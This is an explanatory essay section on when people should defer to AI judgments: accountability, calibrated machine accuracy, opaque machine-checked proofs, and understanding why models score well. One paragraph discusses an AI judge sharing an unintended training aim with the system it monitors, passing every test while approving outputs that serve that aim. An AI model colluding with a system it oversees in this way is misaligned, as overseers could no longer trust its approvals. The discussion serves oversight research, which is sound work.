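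Accountability is another reason. When a decision harms someone, a person or an institution has to explain it, compensate the victim and accept any penalty. A court can fine a company or take away a doctor's licence, but it cannot usefully punish a chatbot. It would be unfair to hold people responsible for decisions they could not change. However, this does not require a person to approve every decision. A car maker is responsible for its automatic brakes, although nobody approves each stop. A reviewer who has to sign hundreds of decisions a day, with no time to read them, takes the blame but has no real control.

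A further reason to prefer a human judge is that an AI judge may share the faults or goals of the system it judges. The experiments on correlated errors show that shared faults are common. Shared goals would be more dangerous. If training had given both systems an aim that their developers did not intend, the judge could do well on every test and still approve outputs that served this aim. A person has not been through the same training and is less likely to share the aim, even if they make more mistakes overall. But this is a reason to want a judge with a different origin, which need not be human. A handwritten proof checker, for example, has no goals to share. Human reviewers can also have bad incentives, such as when their employer pays them for each request they approve.

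### The case for deferring to machines

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient equally whether a doctor or a machine makes it, so if a machine is right more often, letting people overrule it will cause some avoidable harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those who could use an AI model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would have scored better if they had adopted its answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reviews earlier research on human-AI teams and reports that human involvement frequently made results worse when the AI was already better than the person.

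The case for deferring is stronger if the machine is also well calibrated, which means it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and so on. A person can then tell how much to rely on each answer. Someone who overrules such a machine should have a reason that it could not take into account. The engineer might know, for example, that a lawsuit requires the company to keep the database. A vague feeling that the machine is wrong is a good reason only if such feelings have been right often enough in the past.

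People can defer to a machine without giving up authority, just as patients who let a surgeon decide how to operate have still chosen to have the operation.

An organisation can measure a machine's accuracy and calibration only on cases whose answers it eventually learns, and the machine may do worse on unfamiliar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that even a slight variation in a question can change whether the answer is right. It is therefore reasonable to defer to the machine on the kinds of cases where it has done better than people in tests, and to keep checking a random sample of its decisions. People should still decide what the machine is for, which cases it may handle and when to stop using it. They have authority over the aims involved, even if they use machines to help with those decisions.

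### Proofs that people cannot understand

Mathematicians already have to decide whether to accept machine-checked proofs that nobody understands. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis convinced the Lean and Mathlib communities within a day. But in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that this is not what mathematicians should want from a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede point out that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can understand and share. It lets people check for themselves, at least in principle, that a theorem is true, and it contains ideas they can use elsewhere. They admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians sometimes accept bad ones, as they did with Kempe's. But because people can understand these proofs, the community can discuss and correct them over time. A formal proof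 can establish that a theorem is true without offering any of this understanding. De Toffoli and Duede propose a new ideal of proof, which requires a proof to be intelligible and to give insight, and they argue that the AI proofs do not meet it.

Some mathematicians share their disappointment. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI-generated text contributes to mathematics only through the new thoughts it prompts in mathematicians who read it.

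One reply is that the difficulty may be temporary. The computer scientist Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an incomprehensible proof may have a shorter equivalent that people can follow. People can shorten a proof the way programmers simplify tangled code, by using concepts from a shared library instead of building everything from scratch, or by naming a recurring pattern. There is some evidence that this could work for AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs tend to reconstruct arguments from basic facts where a human would cite a known theorem. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects most of the Riemann proof to turn out to be unnecessary. There is no guarantee that a readable version exists, but it is too early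 to rule one out.

Another reply is that people can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. Duede himself defends this view with Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They argue that we can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque AI system, provided that a proof checker that automates human ways of checking confirms its proofs. We can accept this and still want more from a proof. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats justification and understanding as different goals of mathematics, and a machine-checked proof can provide justification without understanding.

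For many tasks an overseer needs only justification, which a machine-checked proof about a program can provide. But nobody has such a proof for most of what AI systems do, so developers have to rely on how the systems behave in tests. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the physicist Mike Winer, who left academia for AI safety research. Winer wants to explain why a model gets a low loss, the measure of error used in training, because then "we'll know if it's getting the loss for the right reasons". A model that does well for the wrong reasons may fail in situations the tests did not cover. Understanding why a model does well can therefore help overseers judge how it will behave in untested cases.
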